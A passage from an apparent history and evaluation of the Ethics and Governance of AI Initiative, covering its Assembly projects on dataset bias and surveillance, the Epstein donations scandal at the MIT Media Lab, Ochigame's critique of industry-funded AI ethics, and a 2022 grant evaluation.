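To make a label, someone who knows the data first writes down where they came from and what each column means, since a program cannot reliably work this out from the file. Software then calculates the statistics and draws the charts. For the last part, the maker must also choose a trustworthy outside source to compare the data with. In the skin cancer example, the statistics would show 19 photographs of light skin for every one of dark skin. The developers could then collect more photographs, test the two groups separately or look for another dataset.

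But the label can show this only if somebody recorded skin colour. It counts empty cells as missing data, but not a column that was never included. It also cannot show whether the entries are true, so if doctors had missed cancers in patients with dark skin, it would count their wrong diagnoses along with the correct ones.

Arrest records leave out offenders whom police never caught, and the label depends on someone who knows how the police work and is willing to write a warning about this. The project's second version, in 2020, gave more space to such warnings and tied them to particular uses, because the same data may suit one purpose and be dangerous for another.

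This project has the best record of later work among those from the two AI cohorts. The Fund gave it a separate grant of $230,000, and it became an organisation of its own. It also worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. Chmielinski told Etulain and colleagues that none of the major dermatology datasets the team assessed represented the range of skin colours. The evaluators thought this finding could matter greatly for public health if people acted on it, but they cite no hospital or company that changed its data or software as a result.

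In 2022 the project still had a part-time team. In July 2024 Chmielinski was using a fellowship at Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy and civil society, to build labels for common datasets on race and ethnicity (Stanford PACS, 2024).

### The 2019 cohort

The next cohort started on 11 March 2019 and had 17 members. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2019 Assembly Cohort* lists among them two Google employees, the DeepMind researcher Iason Gabriel, a naval special warfare officer, and an adviser to the governor of Washington state. In April, the teams had chosen their ideas and were only beginning to develop them, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Assembly* (2019).

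Participants in Assembly 2019 presented four projects on 13 June at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Cambridge. The organisers posted video of the whole event and of each talk with their summary, the Berkman Klein Center's *What We Created During Assembly 2019* (2019). Zittrain said the projects shared a concern with the duties of people who help to spread AI quickly, and with who is responsible for carrying out those duties.

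**AI Blindspot** made printed and digital cards that prompt a team to look for bias while it plans, builds and releases a system. Its members argued that existing audit tools often examine one part of a system and miss problems elsewhere. For example, an employer might check that a hiring program treats men's and women's applications alike without asking whether past promotions were a sensible measure of talent. The cards are cheap and don't require access to code, so managers and lawyers can use them too. But they only help a team that is willing to investigate, and the method doesn't require a company to delay a product if the team finds a problem.

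**Kaleidoscope** went further and called unbiased data a "risky fiction", an argument participants in Rio had also made in 2017. The team started from positionality, the idea that people's social position and experiences shape what they take to be universal. For example, when people decide which online comments count as abusive, a joke between friends in one community may be an insult in another. A system that applies one group's judgment everywhere spreads that group's viewpoint to millions of people.

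The team thought every system would reflect some viewpoint, so they looked for ways to fit each system to the place where people would use it and described them in a white paper. This works best when the users largely agree. But people in the same town or on the same website disagree about what is abusive, and someone must still decide whose view the system will follow.

**Surveillance State of the Union** mapped the network of researchers behind surveillance technology, using government contracts, jointly written papers and public announcements. Its members found that some universities doing surveillance research with US government money also appeared in similar research by Chinese companies implicated in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They wanted researchers who thought of their work as theoretical to see where it might lead. Each link on the map is a reason to investigate further,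 because a shared paper shows that two institutions worked together but not that police ever used the result. When the organisers published their summary, the map was unfinished and the accompanying case studies had not yet appeared.

**Watch Your Words** dealt with software that processes written language. Many developers build applications on ready-made models instead of training their own. If a model has learned from its training text to associate certain jobs with men, a recruitment service built on it may rank women lower, even though the service's developers added no such rule. The team gathered evidence of these biases and suggested ways to reduce them. It argued that the discussion had to reach the developers who use the models as well as the specialists who make them. These developers know most about who will use an application and what harm an error would do, though they may have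 no way to inspect the model's training data.

### What became of the projects and participants

The Fund supported an Assembly accelerator, which gave small grants to teams that wanted to continue. Its total budget was $60,000, about a quarter of what the Data Nutrition Project alone received. Etulain and colleagues credit the cohorts with ten tools, frameworks and other results under this heading, but do not say how many people used them.

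Three projects from the AI cohorts, the Data Nutrition Project, AI Blindspot and equalAIs, returned for a further fellowship in 2021. Part of the equalAIs team developed a successor, Cloak & Pixel, during that fellowship. Kaleidoscope had held at least one workshop by the time the organisers published their 2019 summary, but it did not return in 2021, and nor did Surveillance State of the Union or Watch Your Words. The evaluators' list of 21 products from across the Initiative includes the Data Nutrition Project's dataset label but omits equalAIs and all four of the 2019 projects. There is no documented case of an organisation changing a system because of any of these five, though they may have been used, since a deck of cards or a white paper can circulate without leaving a record.

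The evaluators put more weight on what happened to the participants. One member of the 2019 cohort became a full-time ethicist at the company where they already worked. Another, Ania Calderon, became managing director of Data & Society and told the evaluators that working in a mixed team had led her there. But Calderon already held a senior position in technology policy when she joined Assembly, as executive director of the Open Data Charter. Programmes that select accomplished people should expect many of them to move into good jobs anyway, so it is hard to know how much Assembly contributed without comparing participants with rejected applicants.

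### Disinformation and the end of Assembly

In July 2019, the Berkman Klein Center presented the year's Assembly projects and announced in the same post that the program would work on disinformation in 2020. The scandal over Epstein's donations to the Media Lab broke the following month, so it cannot have caused the change of subject.

The new programme, Assembly: Disinformation, grew out of the original Assembly and two other programmes at the Berkman Klein Center, the Berklett Cybersecurity project and Techtopia, according to the center's *Prior Work Archives*. It added student fellows and a discussion forum for experts alongside the professionals. One of the 2020 teams built Disinfodex, a public database of the disinformation campaigns that large platforms said they had taken down.

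For the program's fifth year, the organisers invited five earlier teams back instead of starting new projects. These were the three AI teams, Disinfodex, and Clean Insights, a 2017 project that lets software makers learn how people use their products while collecting as little personal data as possible. The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Assembly announces 2021 Assembly Fellowship cohort* (2021) counts more than 100 participants and almost 20 projects since 2017.

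All five presented their work online on 17 May 2021, with Zittrain as moderator. The Berkman Klein Center's event page, *Assembly Project Fellowship Showcase* (2021), has a recording and a transcript, and introduces each project with a riddle. The Data Nutrition Project's riddle is about something nutritious that nobody eats. By April 2022, Zittrain had told the evaluators that Assembly was now part of the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, another Berkman Klein programme, which was recruiting a new cohort for that year.

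## The Epstein donations, the dispute over the Initiative's purpose, and its end

In July 2019, federal prosecutors in New York charged the financier Jeffrey Epstein with sex trafficking. Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting a minor for prostitution. He killed himself in jail on 10 August while awaiting trial. Within a month, the Initiative lost its most prominent figure at MIT because of his gifts to the Media Lab.

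### August and September 2019

On 15 August, Ito told colleagues in *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein* that he had met Epstein in 2013, invited him to the lab and visited several of his homes. With Ito's permission, the lab had taken money from foundations that Epstein controlled. Epstein had also invested in Ito's private venture funds. Ito promised to return those investments and to raise as much money for groups that help trafficking survivors as the lab had received from the foundations. He did not mention that Epstein was already a convicted sex offender when they met. Rodrigo Ochigame quit Ito's AI ethics group the same day, after 14 months there, as he later wrote in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019).

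A week later, The Boston Globe reported that Ethan Zuckerman planned to leave, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The broader lessons of the MIT Media Lab's Epstein scandal* (2019). This affected the Initiative directly, because Zuckerman's Center for Civic Media had worked with Berkman Klein on a study of online news. On 22 August, MIT's president, Reif, wrote in *Letter regarding Jeffrey Epstein and MIT* that Epstein had given the university about $800,000 over 20 years. In early September, Ito said he had taken $525,000 from Epstein for the lab and $1.2 million for his own investment funds.

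On Friday 6 September, The New Yorker reported that the lab had raised far more money through Epstein than it had admitted and had tried to hide his role. Associated Press' *Director of MIT's Media Lab steps down over Epstein ties* (2019) summarises the report's main claims, including that Epstein had arranged at least $7.5 million in gifts from Bill Gates and the investor Leon Black, and that the lab had recorded Epstein's own gifts as anonymous although MIT's donor database listed him as "disqualified".

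Ito resigned the next day as Media Lab director and MIT professor. He also left the boards of The New York Times Company, the MacArthur Foundation and the Knight Foundation. According to Basken, in *MIT Media Lab director quits over ‘hidden ties to Epstein’*, he gave up a visiting professorship at Harvard as well. That post was at the law school, where Ito had taught with Zittrain. Alliance magazine quoted Knight's two-sentence confirmation of his departure. Ito had been a trustee of Knight, one of the Initiative's donors, while running one of its two largest recipients.

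### Where Epstein's money went

MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate its dealings with Epstein. In *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020) counted ten donations between 2002 and 2017. The donations totalled $850,000, according to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky received $100,000 in 2002, before Epstein's conviction. The engineer Seth Lloyd received a total of $225,000 in 2012 and 2017, and the Media Lab received $525,000 in six gifts from 2013 to 2017. The lab turned down another $25,000 in February 2019.

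The lawyers interviewed 59 people and reviewed more than 610,000 emails and documents. They found that three MIT vice presidents had known of Epstein's record since 2013 and had let the lab accept his gifts as long as they were small and unpublicised. Ito therefore did not deceive the whole administration, though some readers of the New Yorker report might have concluded that he did.

The lawyers also disputed parts of that report. They said MIT had never coded Epstein as "disqualified", a label that meant only that a donor was inactive or had lost interest. They found no evidence that he had arranged the gifts from Gates and Black, or that the money was his. Signe Swenson, a former fundraiser at the lab, told Axios in *MIT and Jeffrey Epstein's billionaire enablers* (2019) that Epstein kept some control over the Gates and Black money after it arrived, although it went into Ito's discretionary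 fund. The lawyers' finding about whose money it was does not rule this out, since Epstein could have influenced how the lab spent other people's gifts.

Epstein's gifts and the Fund's money reached the Media Lab separately. Epstein gave to MIT, while The Miami Foundation held the Fund's money and paid it out as grants. Etulain and colleagues name four sources for the $26 million, and Epstein is not among them. MIT News does not mention the Fund in its account of his gifts. The Initiative's two grants to the Media Lab totaled $6,167,663, nearly twelve times what Epstein gave the lab. The documented connections between his gifts and the Fund are personal, through Ito and Reid Hoffman.

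### Hoffman and the documents released since 2025

According to Lazarus (2025), in *Newly released emails and a Trump-ordered investigation…*, Ito introduced Hoffman, one of the Fund's two largest donors, to Epstein, and the three men's dealings concerned money for the Media Lab. Hoffman met Epstein at MIT in July 2013 and visited Epstein's private island in 2014 for what Ito called a fundraising event. In 2015 Hoffman invited Epstein to a dinner in Silicon Valley. He later said he had relied on Ito's assurance that MIT had vetted Epstein. The MIT inquiry found that in July 2016 Ito asked Hoffman whether Epstein should attend a Media Lab conference where people might recognise him. The inquiry did not disclose whether or how Hoffman replied.

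When the scandal broke, Hoffman at first defended the lab. When Anand Giridharadas, a writer on the jury of one of its awards, asked about the Epstein money, Hoffman answered in Ito's place. Giridharadas resigned from the jury and complained to The Daily Beast that Hoffman had attacked him before criticising anyone who had helped Epstein. Hoffman apologised in September 2019. He told Axios that by joining fundraising that involved Epstein, "I helped to repair his reputation and perpetuate injustice."

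Hoffman also told Axios that he had last met Epstein in 2015, which was wrong. He corrected himself in February 2026, after the Justice Department released about three million pages on the Epstein case. Raw Story's *Dem donor targeted by Trump explains his Epstein connections* quotes his statement that calendar entries showed further fundraising meetings in 2016 and 2018, all coordinated by Ito. Business Today (2026) dates the last one to 24 March 2018, when the Initiative was in its second year. Hoffman described these meetings as fundraising for the Media Lab, and nothing in his statement indicates that Epstein's money went into the Fund.

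On 16 March 2017, two months after the Fund's launch, Epstein wrote to Hoffman in praise of a "HUGE donor advised fund". The email, released in November 2025, could suggest a closer link to the Fund than it shows. In the text Lazarus reproduces, Epstein meant a charity that would replace federal spending on the arts, climate science and other programmes that President Trump wanted to cut. He did not mention AI, and the released emails do not show a reply.

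Other emails, copied on a third-party website, concern Media Lab projects with different names. An exchange between Epstein and Ito (2016) contains a $12 million proposal for fellowships in "Antidisciplinary Science". In May 2017, months after becoming a principal of a fund for ethics, Ito (2017) was still seeking Epstein's help with fundraising, asking him to help revise a proposal for a "One Science" initiative. The new files have not changed the total of Epstein's gifts, which The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, still reports as $850,000.

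### Whether the scandal ended the Initiative

The Initiative continued after Ito left. Etulain and colleagues count 32 projects under way in 2019, the most in any year, and say it remained active until 2022. Berkman Klein received three annual grants, for 2017 to 2019, totaling $8,314,773. The Media Lab received two, for 2017 and 2018, so its last recorded award came before the scandal. In February 2020, five months after Ito's resignation, the Media Lab filed a final report on its second year.

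A simpler explanation for the end is that the money ran out. The Initiative made awards to nine grantees in 2017, 15 in 2018 and 14 in 2019 (the evaluators could not date one other award). It awarded $23.3 million of the $26 million raised, and the remaining projects finished over the next three years. The donors would have needed to contribute again for the programme to continue at the same size.

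The scandal may still explain why the Media Lab did not get a third grant. Berkman Klein's first-year agreement was dated 18 September 2017. If later awards followed the same calendar, the third was due in September 2019, just as Ito resigned. The donors may have intended to renew both centres' grants and then dropped the Media Lab's, or they may have planned to fund the Media Lab for only two years from the start. The evaluators give only the year of each award, which is too imprecise to show which happened.

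They write that the Initiative's "structure and incentives" did not produce sustained collaboration between the two centres, and found no official effort to bring the funded projects together. They interviewed Ito in January 2022 but do not discuss Epstein. Ito's departure must still have made joint work harder, since he had taught the joint course, helped govern the Fund and brought in one of its main donors. A partnership with stronger institutional ties might have survived losing him. The best-supported conclusion is that the scandal removed the Media Lab's leader from an already loose partnership, and that the Initiative ended later, when it had spent its money.

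### Ochigame's charge

Ochigame's article appeared on 20 December 2019, with the subtitle "How Big Tech Manipulates Academia to Avoid Regulation". It makes a broader accusation than the one about Epstein, and would matter even if Ito had never met him. Ochigame argues that research on "ethical AI", much of it paid for by the Fund, served the technology industry's campaign against binding restrictions. He begins by distinguishing three ways a government can treat a controversial technology:

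1. It can pass no law and leave companies to follow voluntary ethical principles.
2. It can pass a moderate law that encourages or requires technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, without much effect on profits.
3. It can pass a restrictive law that limits or bans the technology.

Ochigame argues that companies accept voluntary principles and moderate laws but oppose restrictive ones. Large companies may prefer a moderate law to none, because they can afford compliance staff and smaller rivals cannot. His example is face recognition. By the end of 2019, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville had banned it, while Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a law that would require bias tests instead.

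On this argument, if the public sees the problem with a technology as bias, the natural remedy is a better-tested product, and university research on fairness supplies both the tests and the respectability. Ochigame points out that the Fund's first director came from Google's policy team, and that Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the same conference on fairness in computing that the Fund supported. He also reports that Cynthia Dwork told him Microsoft managers had encouraged her early work on fairness because the company was developing an advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". He believes Dwork's intentions were honest. Microsoft declined to comment.

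Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and which the Media Lab joined. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on S.B. 10, a California law that would replace cash bail with wider use of risk assessment tools. Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft, which set minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly. Their own research had led them to oppose the tools outright. One colleague wrote that the draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve.

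The staff did add a sentence to the final version saying that many experts thought courts should never detain people on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession" and says the companies gave up little, because none of the major firms in the Partnership sold pretrial tools. That also weakens his case, because profit does not directly explain why companies with no product to protect would want weak rules on bail. Ochigame could answer that a precedent of regulating by technical adjustment would protect the face recognition systems they did sell. This is plausible, but the emails he quotes do not show that anyone at the companies planned it.

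In December 2018 the group urged Ito to leave the Partnership and say so publicly. Ito shared some of their concern. He wrote to David Siegel, a hedge fund manager he described as a potential funder, that the industry groups "water down stuff we try to say." In January 2019, Ochigame attended a meeting where Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of the Partnership, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both said they had begun with better intentions. The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to Ochigame's requests for comment.

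Ochigame concludes that some of the research is useful and nuanced, but that most well-funded work on ethical AI helps companies adjust technologies that the law should restrict. He extends the argument to the military. In November 2019, an advisory board to the US Department of Defense published ethics principles that cited academics whom the Fund had supported. The board avoided the word "fairness" because the Pentagon does not want fights to be fair.

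Some readers agreed with the article. DataEthics' *Follow the Money* suggested that "buys" would be a better word than "manipulates", and Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted the article in their academic collection, *Economies of Virtue*. Access Now, a digital rights group and one of the Fund's grantees, later came to a similar view of the Partnership. It resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, writing that it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

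### What the grants show

The Fund's grant to the ACLU of Massachusetts is the clearest counterexample to Ochigame's charge. The ACLU received $500,000 and used part of it to hire a policy counsel for its campaign against government use of face surveillance. It testified in favour of a statewide moratorium, sued for public records and worked for bans town by town. Etulain and colleagues say the campaign contributed to eight local bans, while the ACLU counts seven in the survey answer they quote. These bans were restrictive laws of the kind Ochigame wanted, and his own list of places with strict bans includes Somerville, Massachusetts.

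Other grants also supported legal limits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which received $235,000, campaigned for a New York City law that requires the police to publish their rules for each surveillance technology. It also filed a brief in a case where the court ordered a company to show a defendant's lawyers the code of its DNA analysis software. In June 2019, six months before the article, Ito and Zittrain had joined Ochigame in telling officials not to adopt pretrial scores, so they did not limit themselves to proposals the Partnership would accept.

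But advocacy groups received only 5% of the Fund's awards. Academic institutions received 80%, and some of their work closely fits Ochigame's description. For example, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a bias test that Amazon built into its tools for customers who train AI models. The test may well have prevented unfair decisions, but Amazon could adopt this technical adjustment without giving up a product. Nobody has sorted the Initiative's 250 or more publications by the kind of regulation they support, so Ochigame's claim about the majority of the work remains untested.

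Zittrain saw the universities' position differently, telling the evaluators that advances in AI would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs" and that the large companies supported more doctoral researchers on these topics than universities did. On this view, some researchers needed outside money to work without depending on a company. The evaluators describe a counterweight to industry as part of the Initiative's original vision.

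The donors complicate that idea. Two technology founders, Hoffman and Omidyar, committed about three-quarters of the Fund, and Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as Ochigame's article discloses, so technology money paid for the criticism too. The two centres also stayed close to the companies. In 2018, before Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress, their members attended a dinner with him to offer views on AI and content moderation. Such access can help a critic influence a company or help the company prepare its defence. The evaluators do not report what changed as a result.

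Zittrain's own policy work falls between the two positions. He and Jack Balkin of Yale developed the idea of "information fiduciaries", under which internet companies would owe their users a legal duty of loyalty, as doctors owe one to patients. The idea influenced the Data Care Act, a bill that US senators proposed in 2018 and again in 2021. A federal agency could enforce the bill's duties, unlike voluntary principles, but companies could go on selling the same services, so Ochigame would probably call the bill moderate.

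His account of the Partnership is convincing because he quotes the emails and Ito's complaints support it. He is less persuasive when he extends the charge to the Fund. Ito, the Fund and the Partnership were connected but did not always want the same thing, and the dispute over S.B. 10 began when researchers in a laboratory the Fund supported opposed the Partnership.

### The 2022 evaluation

In August 2021 The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital to find out what the money had achieved. The evaluators read more than 200 documents that the foundation supplied, mostly proposals and grantees' reports. They asked for 37 interviews and completed 30, of which 25 were with grantees, three with people from the two centres and two with outside organisations. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, and eight replied.

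The evaluators found that the Initiative had distributed $23,325,884 to 39 grantees for 42 projects. Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, and ten linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Another seven, which had received $1.4 million in total, reported no effect beyond the papers or prototypes they had produced. In a random sample of 45 academic publications, about a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Only six grantees were based outside the United States, which the evaluators thought too few for a programme with international ambitions.

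Most of this evidence came from the grantees, who had an interest in reporting success. For example, the evaluators write that Massachusetts changed its bill on pretrial scores in line with the two centres' recommendations, but they cite the centres' own reports and an interview with Ito, and no legislator. The lawmakers may have followed the letter or made the same changes for other reasons. Mozilla listed new rules on political advertising at several platforms among its fellows' results, but admitted that direct attribution was difficult.

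Self-reporting can also miss successes, because some grantees had signed confidentiality agreements with companies and others did not want to endanger a working relationship by claiming credit. The figure of one in four is therefore best read as the share of grantees who could point to a change and thought they had helped cause it. The evaluators might have learned more if the Initiative had decided at the start what to measure. It had no written theory of how its grants would lead to change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct one after the grants had been made.

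### What remains available

Much of the public record is still online in 2026, including the recordings and course notes on the sites of the two centres and ITS Rio. Weinberger's notes remain the fullest account of several early talks. Ito's apology is still on the Media Lab's site, and *Economies of Virtue*, which includes Ochigame's article, is free to download.

The Initiative's website describes its three areas of work. The 2022 evaluation, on the Knight Foundation's site, is a better guide to what followed. It describes each grant and lists 256 publications, but it is less helpful for finding the software because the evaluators had trouble working out which of the 21 products were still active.
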